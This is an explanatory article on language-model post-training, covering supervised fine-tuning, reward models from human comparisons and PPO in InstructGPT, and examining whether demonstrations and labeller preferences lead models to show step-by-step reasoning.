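# Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, and whether human feedback rewards step-by-step answers

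## Fine-tuning, human comparisons and reinforcement learning: the basic method

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, which is called pretraining. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. For example, Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a pretrained model given a question about the capital of France might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through further work called post-training.

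Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people who compare answers, from labels on individual steps, or from a program that checks the result. The source of the scores affects how the model lays out its answers, particularly whether it writes out its reasoning or only states a result.

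The standard historical case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its pretrained model GPT-3 and published in March 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained it in three stages:

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supply | What training maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written answer | The probability of the written answer |
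| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers | The probability of the labellers' choices |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing new | The reward model's score, minus a penalty for drifting |

OpenAI later said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. Lambert calls the three stages the canonical recipe.

### Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

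OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test. Such workers, called labellers or annotators, write, compare or score a model's answers. For the fine-tuning stage, the contractors wrote mostly short example answers, called demonstrations. They also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts, because GPT-3 users at the time seldom phrased their requests as instructions.

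Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the demonstration, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The model is a probability distribution over answers, which reinforcement learning calls a policy and writes as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

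Each term is the negative log-probability the model assigns to one token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to exactly what the labeller wrote. Lambert notes that pretraining uses the same loss. Fine-tuning, however, leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions.

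A school arithmetic problem asks how many punches Joe throws in a fight of five three-minute rounds if he averages 25 punches a minute. *Reasoning Graph Enhanced Exemplars Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2024), a paper on choosing worked examples for prompts, includes a version of this problem. Suppose the demonstration is just "375", this is a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss is then −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. When training has raised the probability to 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. If the demonstration works out the minutes first, the loss covers all of that text too, and the final "375" counts no more than any other token.

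So the loss rewards similarity to one particular text. It doesn't mark any answer as bad, and it gives no credit to an equally good answer in different words. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on demonstrations held back from training began to get worse after a single pass through the data. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because the extra passes improved both the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings. The model could please labellers more while predicting their exact words less well, which is a fair reason to ask people for something other than more demonstrations.

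### A reward model from comparisons

In the next stage, the labellers ranked model answers instead of writing their own. They saw between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, each of which labels one of two answers to the same prompt as better. Four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36, so 33,207 prompts yielded several hundred thousand pairs. The researchers dropped pairs that labellers marked as ties.

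The reward model turns these comparisons into a score for any answer. It is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$. To link scores to choices, the method borrows the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

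$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. For a pair in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser), the loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all the pairs from a prompt. If the winner already leads by one point, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the two scores apart much harder. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average.

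This stage optimises for predicting which answer a labeller chooses, whatever the reason. The label is the same whether the labeller prefers an answer because it is right, because it is polite or because it looks thorough.

The labels are also noisy. Labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, give or take 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, so a better reward model could probably have scored only slightly higher.

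### Reinforcement learning against the score

For the last stage, labellers supplied nothing new. The policy received a customer's prompt and wrote an answer, and the reward model scored it. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a limit on how far one update could shift the probabilities. OpenAI ran this for 256,000 answers, or about eight for each prompt. The objective, which training maximises, is

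$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(x)\big].$$

The first expectation is over prompts and over the answers the current policy generates for them. Inside it, $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score. The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the fine-tuned starting model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. On average, the log ratio equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

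The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements. It was trained on a limited range of answers, and a policy that moves far from that range can produce text that scores well but that no labeller would like. The penalty discourages this, but only weakly in InstructGPT. With OpenAI's setting of $\beta = 0.02$, an answer that has become ten times as likely as under the starting model loses 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.05 points. A one-point lead in the reward model's score easily outweighs that.

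The term with $\gamma$ mixes ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning. Without it, early runs made the model worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Adding it reversed most of these losses, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before.

For step-by-step reasoning, the most important feature of this set-up is that $r(x, y)$ is one number for the whole answer. Ouyang and colleagues describe the task as a bandit environment, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one answer and gets one reward before the episode ends. PPO also trains a second network to estimate, token by token, how well an answer is going, which helps to spread credit along the text. But that network learns from the same single score and the KL penalty. If an answer contains four good steps and one bad one, nothing in the training signal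 marks the bad one. The KL penalty applies at every token, but it measures only distance from the starting model, not quality.

Lambert draws a similar contrast. Supervised fine-tuning updates the model token by token to copy a target text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback updates it based on the whole response, without a target text, and can push the model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones.

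The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model (175 billion parameters) to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. They rated the model with fine-tuning alone between GPT-3 and the final version. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned its trainers' particular tastes.

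These figures, however, measure which responses people preferred on a particular mix of requests. Nearly half of the customer prompts asked for a piece of writing. Question answering, brainstorming and chat made up much of the rest, and no category was listed for mathematics. InstructGPT shows that the three stages change what a model writes, but it gives little direct evidence on whether they favour written-out reasoning.

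Lambert describes a later recipe, Tülu 3, an open one from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024. It used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million comparisons, then added a short round of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result. DeepSeek-R1 made that kind of reinforcement learning the main part of training. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one model. Training still starts with imitation and then uses a reward, often with some restraint on how much the model may change.

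### Answers that show their steps

A step-by-step answer writes out intermediate reasoning before its result, while a direct answer gives only the result. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called this reasoning a chain of thought, defined as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". They found that large models would produce one without further training if the prompt contained a few worked examples, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, this method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models (PaLM was Google's model family at the time).

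The definition says "before" because a language model writes from left to right, with each token depending on the ones already there, so only steps written before the result can affect it. Wei and colleagues tested this by having models give the answer first and the reasoning second, and the gain disappeared. They also had models write a row of dots in place of the steps to see whether extra computing time was enough, and it was not. Asking for only an equation helped on problems of one or two steps but did little for GSM8K.

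In 2022, the benefit of writing out steps appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. On problems that needed a single operation, the large models improved very little or did slightly worse.

The best-known result is from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which dropped the worked examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." This raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems. The gain depended on the content of the added sentence. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and a remark about a good restaurant nearby gave 17.5%. With eight worked examples in the prompt, accuracy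 was 33.8% when the examples gave only the answers and 93.0% when they also showed the steps.

The jump from 17.7% to 78.7% shows that this model was far more accurate with steps than without. In the low-scoring condition, the prompt ended with words to the effect of "the answer is", so the model had to produce a number at once. The comparison therefore does not show how often the model would have written steps on its own, which training on feedback might change.

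The result also isn't about reinforcement learning. Kojima and colleagues group text-davinci-002 with the InstructGPT models, but according to OpenAI's description, reported on the LessWrong page *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, it was trained by supervised fine-tuning alone, on human demonstrations and model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning (PPO). The original GPT-3, which had no such fine-tuning, improved only from 3.3% to 19.0% on the same test. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the model better at using steps, but the two models could differ in other ways, and OpenAI had not published enough about their training to show whether fine-tuning was the cause.

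Answering step by step can also lower accuracy. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, Kojima and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 68.8% to 64.6%. In arithmetic, the model sometimes reached the right number and kept calculating. When asked how much a man had spent on a ferris wheel ride, it correctly worked out 81 dollars, then subtracted this from the price of all his tickets and answered 36.

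### One question, four answers

Joe's fight lasts 5 × 3 = 15 minutes, and 15 × 25 = 375 punches. Here are four answers that a model might give:

| Answer | Text | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "375." | None | Right |
| B | "5 rounds of 3 minutes is 15 minutes. 15 times 25 is 375." | All correct | Right |
| C | "5 plus 3 is 15 minutes. 15 times 25 is 375." | One false | Right |
| D | "5 rounds of 3 minutes is 15 minutes. 15 times 25 is 365." | Sound plan, slip in the multiplication | Wrong |

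A is a direct answer, and the other three are step-by-step. C may look contrived, since 5 plus 3 is 8 and the model happened to reach the number it needed, but such answers do occasionally occur. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct GSM8K answers from a model and found two that were correct by coincidence. Kojima and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind 6% of the correct MultiArith answers they sampled.

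Answers like D are more common among the failures. Of 50 wrong answers that Wei and colleagues examined, 46% had nearly correct reasoning, with only a calculation error, a mix-up of symbols or one missing step. In tests by Kojima and colleagues, one model had to calculate the total price of five roses and five daisies at 6 dollars each. It correctly set up 5 × 6 + 5 × 6, then wrote 60 + 30 and answered 90.

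Four is also the smallest number of answers that InstructGPT's labellers ranked at a time. A labeller who ranked A to D would produce six comparisons, and the reward model would learn to give each answer one score. C's score would have to reflect both a false statement and a correct result, and D's score would have to reflect both a good method and a wrong number.

Feedback can apply to the whole answer, to each step, or only to the final result. When it applies to the whole answer, as in InstructGPT, someone judges everything together, including tone, length and layout. Step-by-step feedback gives each line of the reasoning a separate label, while feedback on the final result considers only the number at the end. Each kind of feedback ranks A, B, C and D differently, and reinforcement learning makes the highest-ranked answers more common.

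## Demonstrations: what supervised fine-tuning teaches about showing steps

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains many questions like the one about Joe's punches. A fraction $q$ of the demonstrations write out the working, and the rest give only the number. The first token usually reveals the format, since "375" opens a direct answer and "5 rounds" opens a step-by-step one. If $p$ is the probability that the model opens with working, the average loss on that choice is

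$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. So the model learns to show steps about as often as the labellers did. The formula contains nothing about accuracy. If writing steps would make the model right four times as often, the best value of $p$ is still $q$.

What users see also depends on how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Tests often use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. This can favour direct answers, because explanations can begin in more ways than direct answers can. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations show working, split evenly between openings with "5", "Joe" and "First", and the other 40% give only the answer, "375". Each of the three openings gets a probability of 0.2, "375" gets 0.4, and greedy decoding produces the bare number every time.

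### How long InstructGPT's demonstrations were

InstructGPT's demonstrations left little room for working. Ouyang and colleagues give their lengths in tokens, for training and validation examples together:

| Who wrote the prompt | Demonstrations | Mean | Median | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 12,845 | 38 | 18 | 9 or fewer | 41 or more |
| Customers | 1,533 | 88 | 39 | 15 or fewer | 88 or more |

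Answer B to Joe's question has two short steps and takes roughly 15 tokens. The median demonstration on a contractor's prompt is just about long enough for that, but too short to work through a problem with five or six steps.

The demonstrations were short partly because of how OpenAI built the set. Contractors often wrote one instruction, such as to give the sentiment of a tweet, along with several queries and their responses ("Positive" or "Negative"). OpenAI turned each query into a separate training example and put the other queries and their responses in the prompt. That explains why these prompts averaged 437 tokens while the demonstrations averaged 38.

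Length is only indirect evidence of whether the demonstrations showed steps, though. Some answers, such as sentiment labels, are short because the task needs no steps. The means are also about twice the medians, so a minority of demonstrations were much longer than the rest, and some of those may have contained reasoning. Still, a model that imitated this set would have had much more practice at short answers than at worked solutions.

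### Demonstrations that include the working

OpenAI had already collected the opposite kind of data for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes 8,500 problems, 7,500 of them for training, which each take two to eight steps to solve. The researchers told the writers to explain their work as much as possible, in whatever style they liked. The researchers also added a note in double angle brackets after each calculation, so that a calculator program could fill in the result when a model wrote the same kind of note.

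They then fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on each format. It solved 20.6% of the test problems after training on full solutions and 5.2% after training on final answers alone. Part of the gap may come from the calculator, which helps only a model that writes out its calculations. Still, the model trained on final answers learned the format of its examples, even though it solved fewer problems that way.

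Google researchers ran a similar test on a much broader set of tasks. The Flan 2022 collection combines more than 1,800 tasks, including some whose answers contain a chain of thought. Chung and colleagues first used it in 2022 to fine-tune Google's PaLM. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, took the collection apart by fine-tuning a smaller model, T5 with 3 billion parameters, on versions with one ingredient missing. These are its scores (%) with and without the chain-of-thought data:

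| Test | Examples in the prompt | All data | Chain-of-thought data left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chain-of-thought tasks | No | 35.8 | 28.8 |
| | Yes | 34.1 | 24.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, step by step | No | 33.9 | 18.2 |
| | Yes | 35.2 | 12.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, direct | No | 26.2 | 18.2 |
| | Yes | 39.3 | 30.0 |
| Eight tasks from the training mix | No | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| | Yes | 74.8 | 73.2 |

BIG-Bench Hard is a group of 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than people. Without the chain-of-thought data, and with examples in the prompt, the model scored 30.0% when it answered directly and 12.0% when it had to reason first. Including the data nearly closed that gap, although direct answers still did slightly better. Leaving the data out barely changed the scores on familiar tasks, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the low score for reasoning on BIG-Bench Hard.

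In a second comparison, Longpre and colleagues gave every data source equal weight and removed one at a time. Removing the chain-of-thought data cut the score on the chain-of-thought tasks from 41.4% to 29.1%, while removing any other source changed that score by less than 3 points. This is good evidence that demonstrations with steps teach a small model to reason in writing when asked to, though it doesn't show how often the model would do so without being asked.

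### Fine-tuning that removes the steps

Imitation can also undo a habit a model already has. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical and common-sense questions, using answers without steps. When they then asked the models for step-by-step answers, accuracy was in many cases lower than before fine-tuning, especially for the small Llama model. They had planned to leave out the steps for GSM8K too, but training on its answers alone did not improve accuracy, so they restored the written solutions.

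The clearest evidence comes from newer models, many of which write a reasoning trace, a passage of reasoning separate from the answer meant for the user. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small open models of this kind on chemistry questions. Each demonstration gave an explanation and then the answer, but no separate trace. By the end, two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, had stopped writing traces on chemistry questions altogether, though their accuracy on those questions had risen to between 50% and 57%.

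The habit also weakened on problems outside the training set. With its default format, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace on only 60% of GSM8K problems after the chemistry training, and its overall accuracy fell to 80%. It got 98% of the problems with complete traces right, which implies only about 53% on the others. Those others may have been harder, so the missing traces may not explain the whole difference. Nemotron-7B kept nearly all its traces on GSM8K, so the loss doesn't always extend to other kinds of problems.

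Qwen3's default format marks a missing trace with an empty block, and the ordinary loss trains the model to reproduce it, so Twist and colleagues tried leaving the block out of the loss. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B then kept many more of their traces on chemistry and a high share of them on GSM8K, while still learning from the new answers. The fix worked less well for Olmo-3-7B, which mostly failed by leaving its traces unfinished. These are small models, tested on 256 questions per set, but the result for Qwen3 is what we would expect, since training on empty blocks had taught the model to leave its traces empty.

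### Why early ChatGPT showed its steps unasked

By early 2023, ChatGPT was writing out steps on arithmetic problems without being told to. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, tested this in three ways. Two came from Kojima and colleagues: forcing an answer at once, and adding "Let's think step by step" after the question. In the third, ChatGPT got the question alone. Unless it had to answer at once, a second query extracted the final answer from whatever it had written. The accuracies (%) were:

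| Task | Answer at once | No instruction | Told to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 75.8 | 74.4 |
| MultiArith | 79.0 | 91.8 | 96.0 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 31.1 | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| SVAMP | 76.7 | 81.1 | 78.1 |
| AddSub | 86.3 | 87.3 | 81.8 |
| SingleEQ | 87.8 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Working out dates | 46.1 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| Joining last letters of words | 1.0 | 2.6 | 70.4 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 30.7 | 27.7 | 58.9 |
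| Coin flips | 31.4 | 20.0 | 34.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.0 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| StrategyQA | 63.1 | 55.5 | 55.9 |

The first six tasks are arithmetic. On GSM8K, ChatGPT did far better when given only the question than when it had to answer at once. Telling it to reason didn't help further. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.4%, a difference of about 18 questions out of 1,319, which could be chance. On last letters and swapped objects, ChatGPT did little or no better with the question alone than when forced to answer at once, but telling it to reason improved accuracy greatly. In one example, three people swap balls. Given only the question, ChatGPT picked the wrong ball without showing any working. When told to reason, it followed each swap and picked the right one.

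The results on the date problems are much like those on GSM8K, which does not fit Chen and colleagues' description of a divide between arithmetic and everything else. The table is indirect evidence about format, since it gives accuracy and not the share of answers that contained steps.

They suggest that ChatGPT had memorised an instruction. On this view, OpenAI's fine-tuning data paired arithmetic problems with a request to reason step by step, and ChatGPT learned to respond to such problems as if the request were there even when it was not. They call this plausible but say that it needs more rigorous tests. A simpler explanation is that the demonstrations for plain arithmetic questions contained steps, in which case ChatGPT would produce steps by ordinary imitation, without having memorised an instruction.

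They also suspect that CommonsenseQA was in the fine-tuning data, because the instruction to reason didn't help on it. That inference is weak. Kojima and colleagues had seen the same instruction lower text-davinci-002's score on the same test, so written reasoning may just not help with this task.

One of their examples is Joe's fight. Given the question alone, ChatGPT calculated 75 punches a round and then 375 in total, and it put each calculation inside double angle brackets, as GSM8K's solutions do. When told to think step by step, it wrote the same two steps in prose, without the brackets. Few people would invent those brackets or ask for them, so ChatGPT had very probably learned from GSM8K solutions or copies of them.

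We can't tell from the brackets when ChatGPT learned them. OpenAI published GSM8K on the web in 2021, so the solutions could have been in the pretraining text. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI mixed GSM8K's training problems into GPT-4's data, and they suggest that ChatGPT saw similar mathematics data during pretraining. That supports pretraining as the explanation at least as well as it supports their own. Worked solutions are common on the web for arithmetic problems but not for last-letter puzzles, so pretraining alone could produce much of the pattern in the table.

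Another possibility is that labellers preferred answers with steps and reinforcement learning made such answers more common. One example is slight evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, but when asked how many red blocks were in a tower, it gave a wrong one-sentence answer, as did text-davinci-002. ChatGPT set up an equation and got it right. But this is a single question, and the models may have differed in their data as well as their training method.

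Outsiders could not decide between these explanations. They could query only the finished ChatGPT, whose behaviour combined the effects of every training stage, and OpenAI had released neither its weights nor its training data. A proper test would compare the same model before and after each stage, or train two copies on demonstrations that differed only in whether the arithmetic answers showed steps.

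### Steps that are already in the pretrained model

Part of that test was possible with pretrained models whose weights were published and with Google's own models. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked for step-by-step answers in models that had not been fine-tuned. They gave each model a plain question, took the ten most probable first tokens, and let the model continue from each with greedy decoding, which produced ten answers per question.

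One problem is to find the price of 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, when every second glass costs only 60% of that. PaLM-2's largest version immediately gave the wrong answer, "$60.00", when it started with the most probable first token. When it started with the tenth most probable token instead, it wrote "We can calculate" and worked out the right answer, 64 dollars.

To choose among the ten answers without knowing which was right, the researchers measured the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. For the glasses problem, the gap was 0.029 for the direct answer and 0.994 for the one with steps. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K problems, the answer with the largest gap contained steps.

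Picking answers this way raised PaLM-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%. Choosing the most common result from ten random samples reached only 40.6%, because nearly all the samples began with a direct answer. The fine-tuned version of the model scored 67.8% with ordinary greedy decoding. For the smaller Mistral-7B, the method raised accuracy from 9.9% to 25.1%, while the fine-tuned version scored 31.2%.

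So fine-tuning need not create the habit of writing steps. For school arithmetic, it may largely move a format the model can already produce from tenth most likely to most likely. This also affects how much fine-tuning should come before reinforcement learning, which can strengthen only what the model sometimes writes. We still can't tell from this why ChatGPT showed its steps, since demonstrations and labellers' preferences could each have made a format learned in pretraining more common.

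Wang and Zhou also found that the models could usually produce correct reasoning when a problem needed one or two steps, but struggled at three or more. On artificial tasks, the models lost track of which statements were true, or calculated from left to right regardless of the correct order. Worked examples in the prompt taught them a procedure for these tasks that they did not otherwise follow. Demonstrations in fine-tuning may do the same for unfamiliar kinds of problem.

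### Whether current models still need the instruction

Asking for step-by-step reasoning has become less important for many newer models. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested GSM8K questions with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". The instruction raised the accuracy of Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, from 83.8% to 86.1%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 88.6% to 90.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, gained much more, from 67.3% to 81.4%. In one answer to a plain question, Llama gave a wrong result first, reached the right one in its explanation, and then returned to the wrong one.

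Worked examples in the prompt, which had been useful in 2022, now lowered scores in some cases. With examples from GSM8K, Mathstral scored at most 74.2%, almost 10 points below its score on the question alone, though the same examples helped Llama. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that copying an unfamiliar style distracts a model that already has a good one.

These three models date from 2024. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) also tested models trained to reason before answering. The instruction improved those models only marginally and made their responses take 20% to 80% longer. Models without that training improved modestly on average, particularly if they did not already reason by default, but their answers became more variable. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

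A habit of reasoning can also fade within a single conversation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers asked models to keep a running sum over many turns and told them to think step by step. The models without built-in reasoning stopped reasoning step by step after a few turns and copied the short format of their earlier answers. The researchers had to keep the earlier reasoning in the conversation to prevent this. Models trained to reason before answering kept reasoning even though the researchers deleted their earlier reasoning after each turn.

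## Comparisons: whether labellers prefer answers that show their steps

Demonstrations set how often a model shows its steps when reinforcement learning begins. A common explanation of what happens next is that people like to see the working, so training on their choices produces more of it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The answers that labellers compare often differ in whether they show steps.
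2. When they differ, labellers tend to choose the answer with steps.
3. The reward model learns to give such answers higher scores.
4. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy write them more often.

The conclusion holds only if all four claims are true. Anyone with a set of comparisons can check the claims about the answers and the labellers without training a model, because only the claims about the reward model and reinforcement learning depend on how training works.

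*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature on which the two compared answers differ, so labellers could favour it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which answer labellers choose. If both answers to every prompt show steps, even a strong preference for steps won't show up in the labels, however many are collected.

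### How often compared answers differ in their steps

Suppose one model writes both answers to a question, and each answer independently shows steps with probability $p$. The probability that exactly one of them shows steps is $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and about 2% when it is 0.99. So the more thoroughly fine-tuning has taught a model to show its steps, the less often labellers can choose between an answer with steps and one without.

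Only three of the six comparisons among the four answers about Joe's punches compare the direct answer, A, with an answer that shows steps. The other three compare B, C and D with each other, so they can teach a reward model what good steps look like but not whether to show steps.

The way researchers generate the answers also affects what the labels measure, even when labellers get the same instruction. Labellers for the datasets PRISM and Community Alignment were both asked to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, sampled with a lot of randomness, and Movva and colleagues found that these differed in style, in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment used a single model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and those differed mainly in content.

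*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting direct answers. It used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to mark which answer in a pair showed more of each of 40 traits, or neither. One trait, "provides conclusions without full reasoning", is close to answering directly. Gemini marked a difference on this trait in only 2% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors talk to two anonymous models and vote for one. The share was also 2% in MultiPref, which has both expert and non-expert labellers, and 4% in PRISM.

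These percentages could be far too low. In a separate test, Findeis and colleagues compared newer models' answers with GPT-4o's and had a second AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, repeat Gemini's work. This trait was among those where the two models' markings differed most. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-5.1-Chat's tendency to skip the reasoning scored 0.05 with Gemini and 0.58 with Claude. Gemini seems to apply the description sparingly. Even if the true share in Arena were five times as high, nine in ten comparisons would carry no information about whether to show reasoning. The share could be quite different for mathematics questions alone.

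### How correct answers make steps look popular

Suppose that step-by-step answers to some set of questions are right 80% of the time and direct answers 50% of the time. The labellers care only about whether the result is right. If both answers are right or both are wrong, they toss a coin. Assuming that the two answers succeed or fail independently, there are four cases:

| Step-by-step answer | Direct answer | Probability | Chance that steps win | Contribution |
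|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Right | Right | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 |

Answers that show their steps win 65% of the comparisons, even though no labeller prefers steps for their own sake. In the Bradley-Terry model, this win rate corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. A reward model that could detect an answer's format but not its correctness would learn to give answers with steps this bonus, while one that could detect correctness perfectly would reward correctness and give steps no bonus.

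More generally, if step-by-step answers are right with probability $a$ and direct answers with probability $b$, such labellers choose steps with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b).$$

This holds even if the two answers tend to fail on the same questions. For example, early ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K was 31.8 points higher when it didn't have to answer at once, so labellers who cared only about results would have preferred those answers about 66% of the time. On the common-sense test where reasoning lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy by about 4 points, the same labellers would have chosen the answers with steps slightly less than half the time. Someone who saw only the votes might conclude that people like steps in arithmetic and dislike them in common-sense questions, even though these labellers judged only the results.

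How researchers treat ties also matters a lot. If the labellers in the example marked ties instead of tossing a coin, and the researchers dropped those pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, answers with steps would win 80% of the remaining comparisons. Their lead would be 1.39 points instead of 0.62, even though the answers and the labellers' values would be the same.

Comparisons can also hide the value of steps, because the labels record which answer won but not by how much. Suppose a model gets seven out of ten questions right in either format, and labellers slightly prefer the direct answer on those. On the other three, only the step-by-step answer is right, and labellers strongly prefer it. The direct answer wins 70% of the comparisons, even though only the step-by-step answer is right on all ten questions. A reward model given only the format would score step-by-step answers 0.85 points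 lower.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, develop this point with voting theory. They treat each question as a voter and each way of answering as a candidate. A cautious way of answering that does fairly well on every question can be the best overall and still lose most head-to-head votes. They prove that for any pretrained model, and any training method that learns only from comparisons, there is some goal on which the best result the model could have achieved exceeds the actual result by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of ways of answering available to the model. This is true even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, provided the model faces many more questions than it can tell apart.

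The theorem is about the worst case, and it doesn't establish that showing steps is such a case. One remedy Zhao and colleagues suggest is to have labellers declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the example with ten questions, this would remove the seven near-ties, and answers with steps would win every remaining comparison. Another is to supplement the comparisons with a small number of scores that record how good an answer is.

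### How a labeller might rank the four answers

All four answers to Joe's question are short enough to check, but a labeller may not check every line. Answer C begins "5 plus 3 is 15 minutes" but reaches the right total, and D has a sound plan but the wrong total. Five imaginary labellers could rank the answers as follows. The last column counts how often each labeller prefers the answer with steps in the three comparisons with A, counting a tie as half.

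| What the labeller checks | What the labeller likes | Ranking | Steps beat A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | Only a right result | A = B = C, then D | 1 of 3 |
| Every line | Sound working | B, A, C, D | 1 of 3 |
| The result | Visible working | B = C, then A, D | 2 of 3 |
| Nothing | Visible working | B = C = D, then A | 3 of 3 |
| The result | Brevity | A, then B = C, then D | 0 of 3 |

The labeller who ignores the working and the labeller who reads it most carefully choose answers with steps equally often. But the careful reader prefers B to A and A to C, while the other has no preference in either pair.

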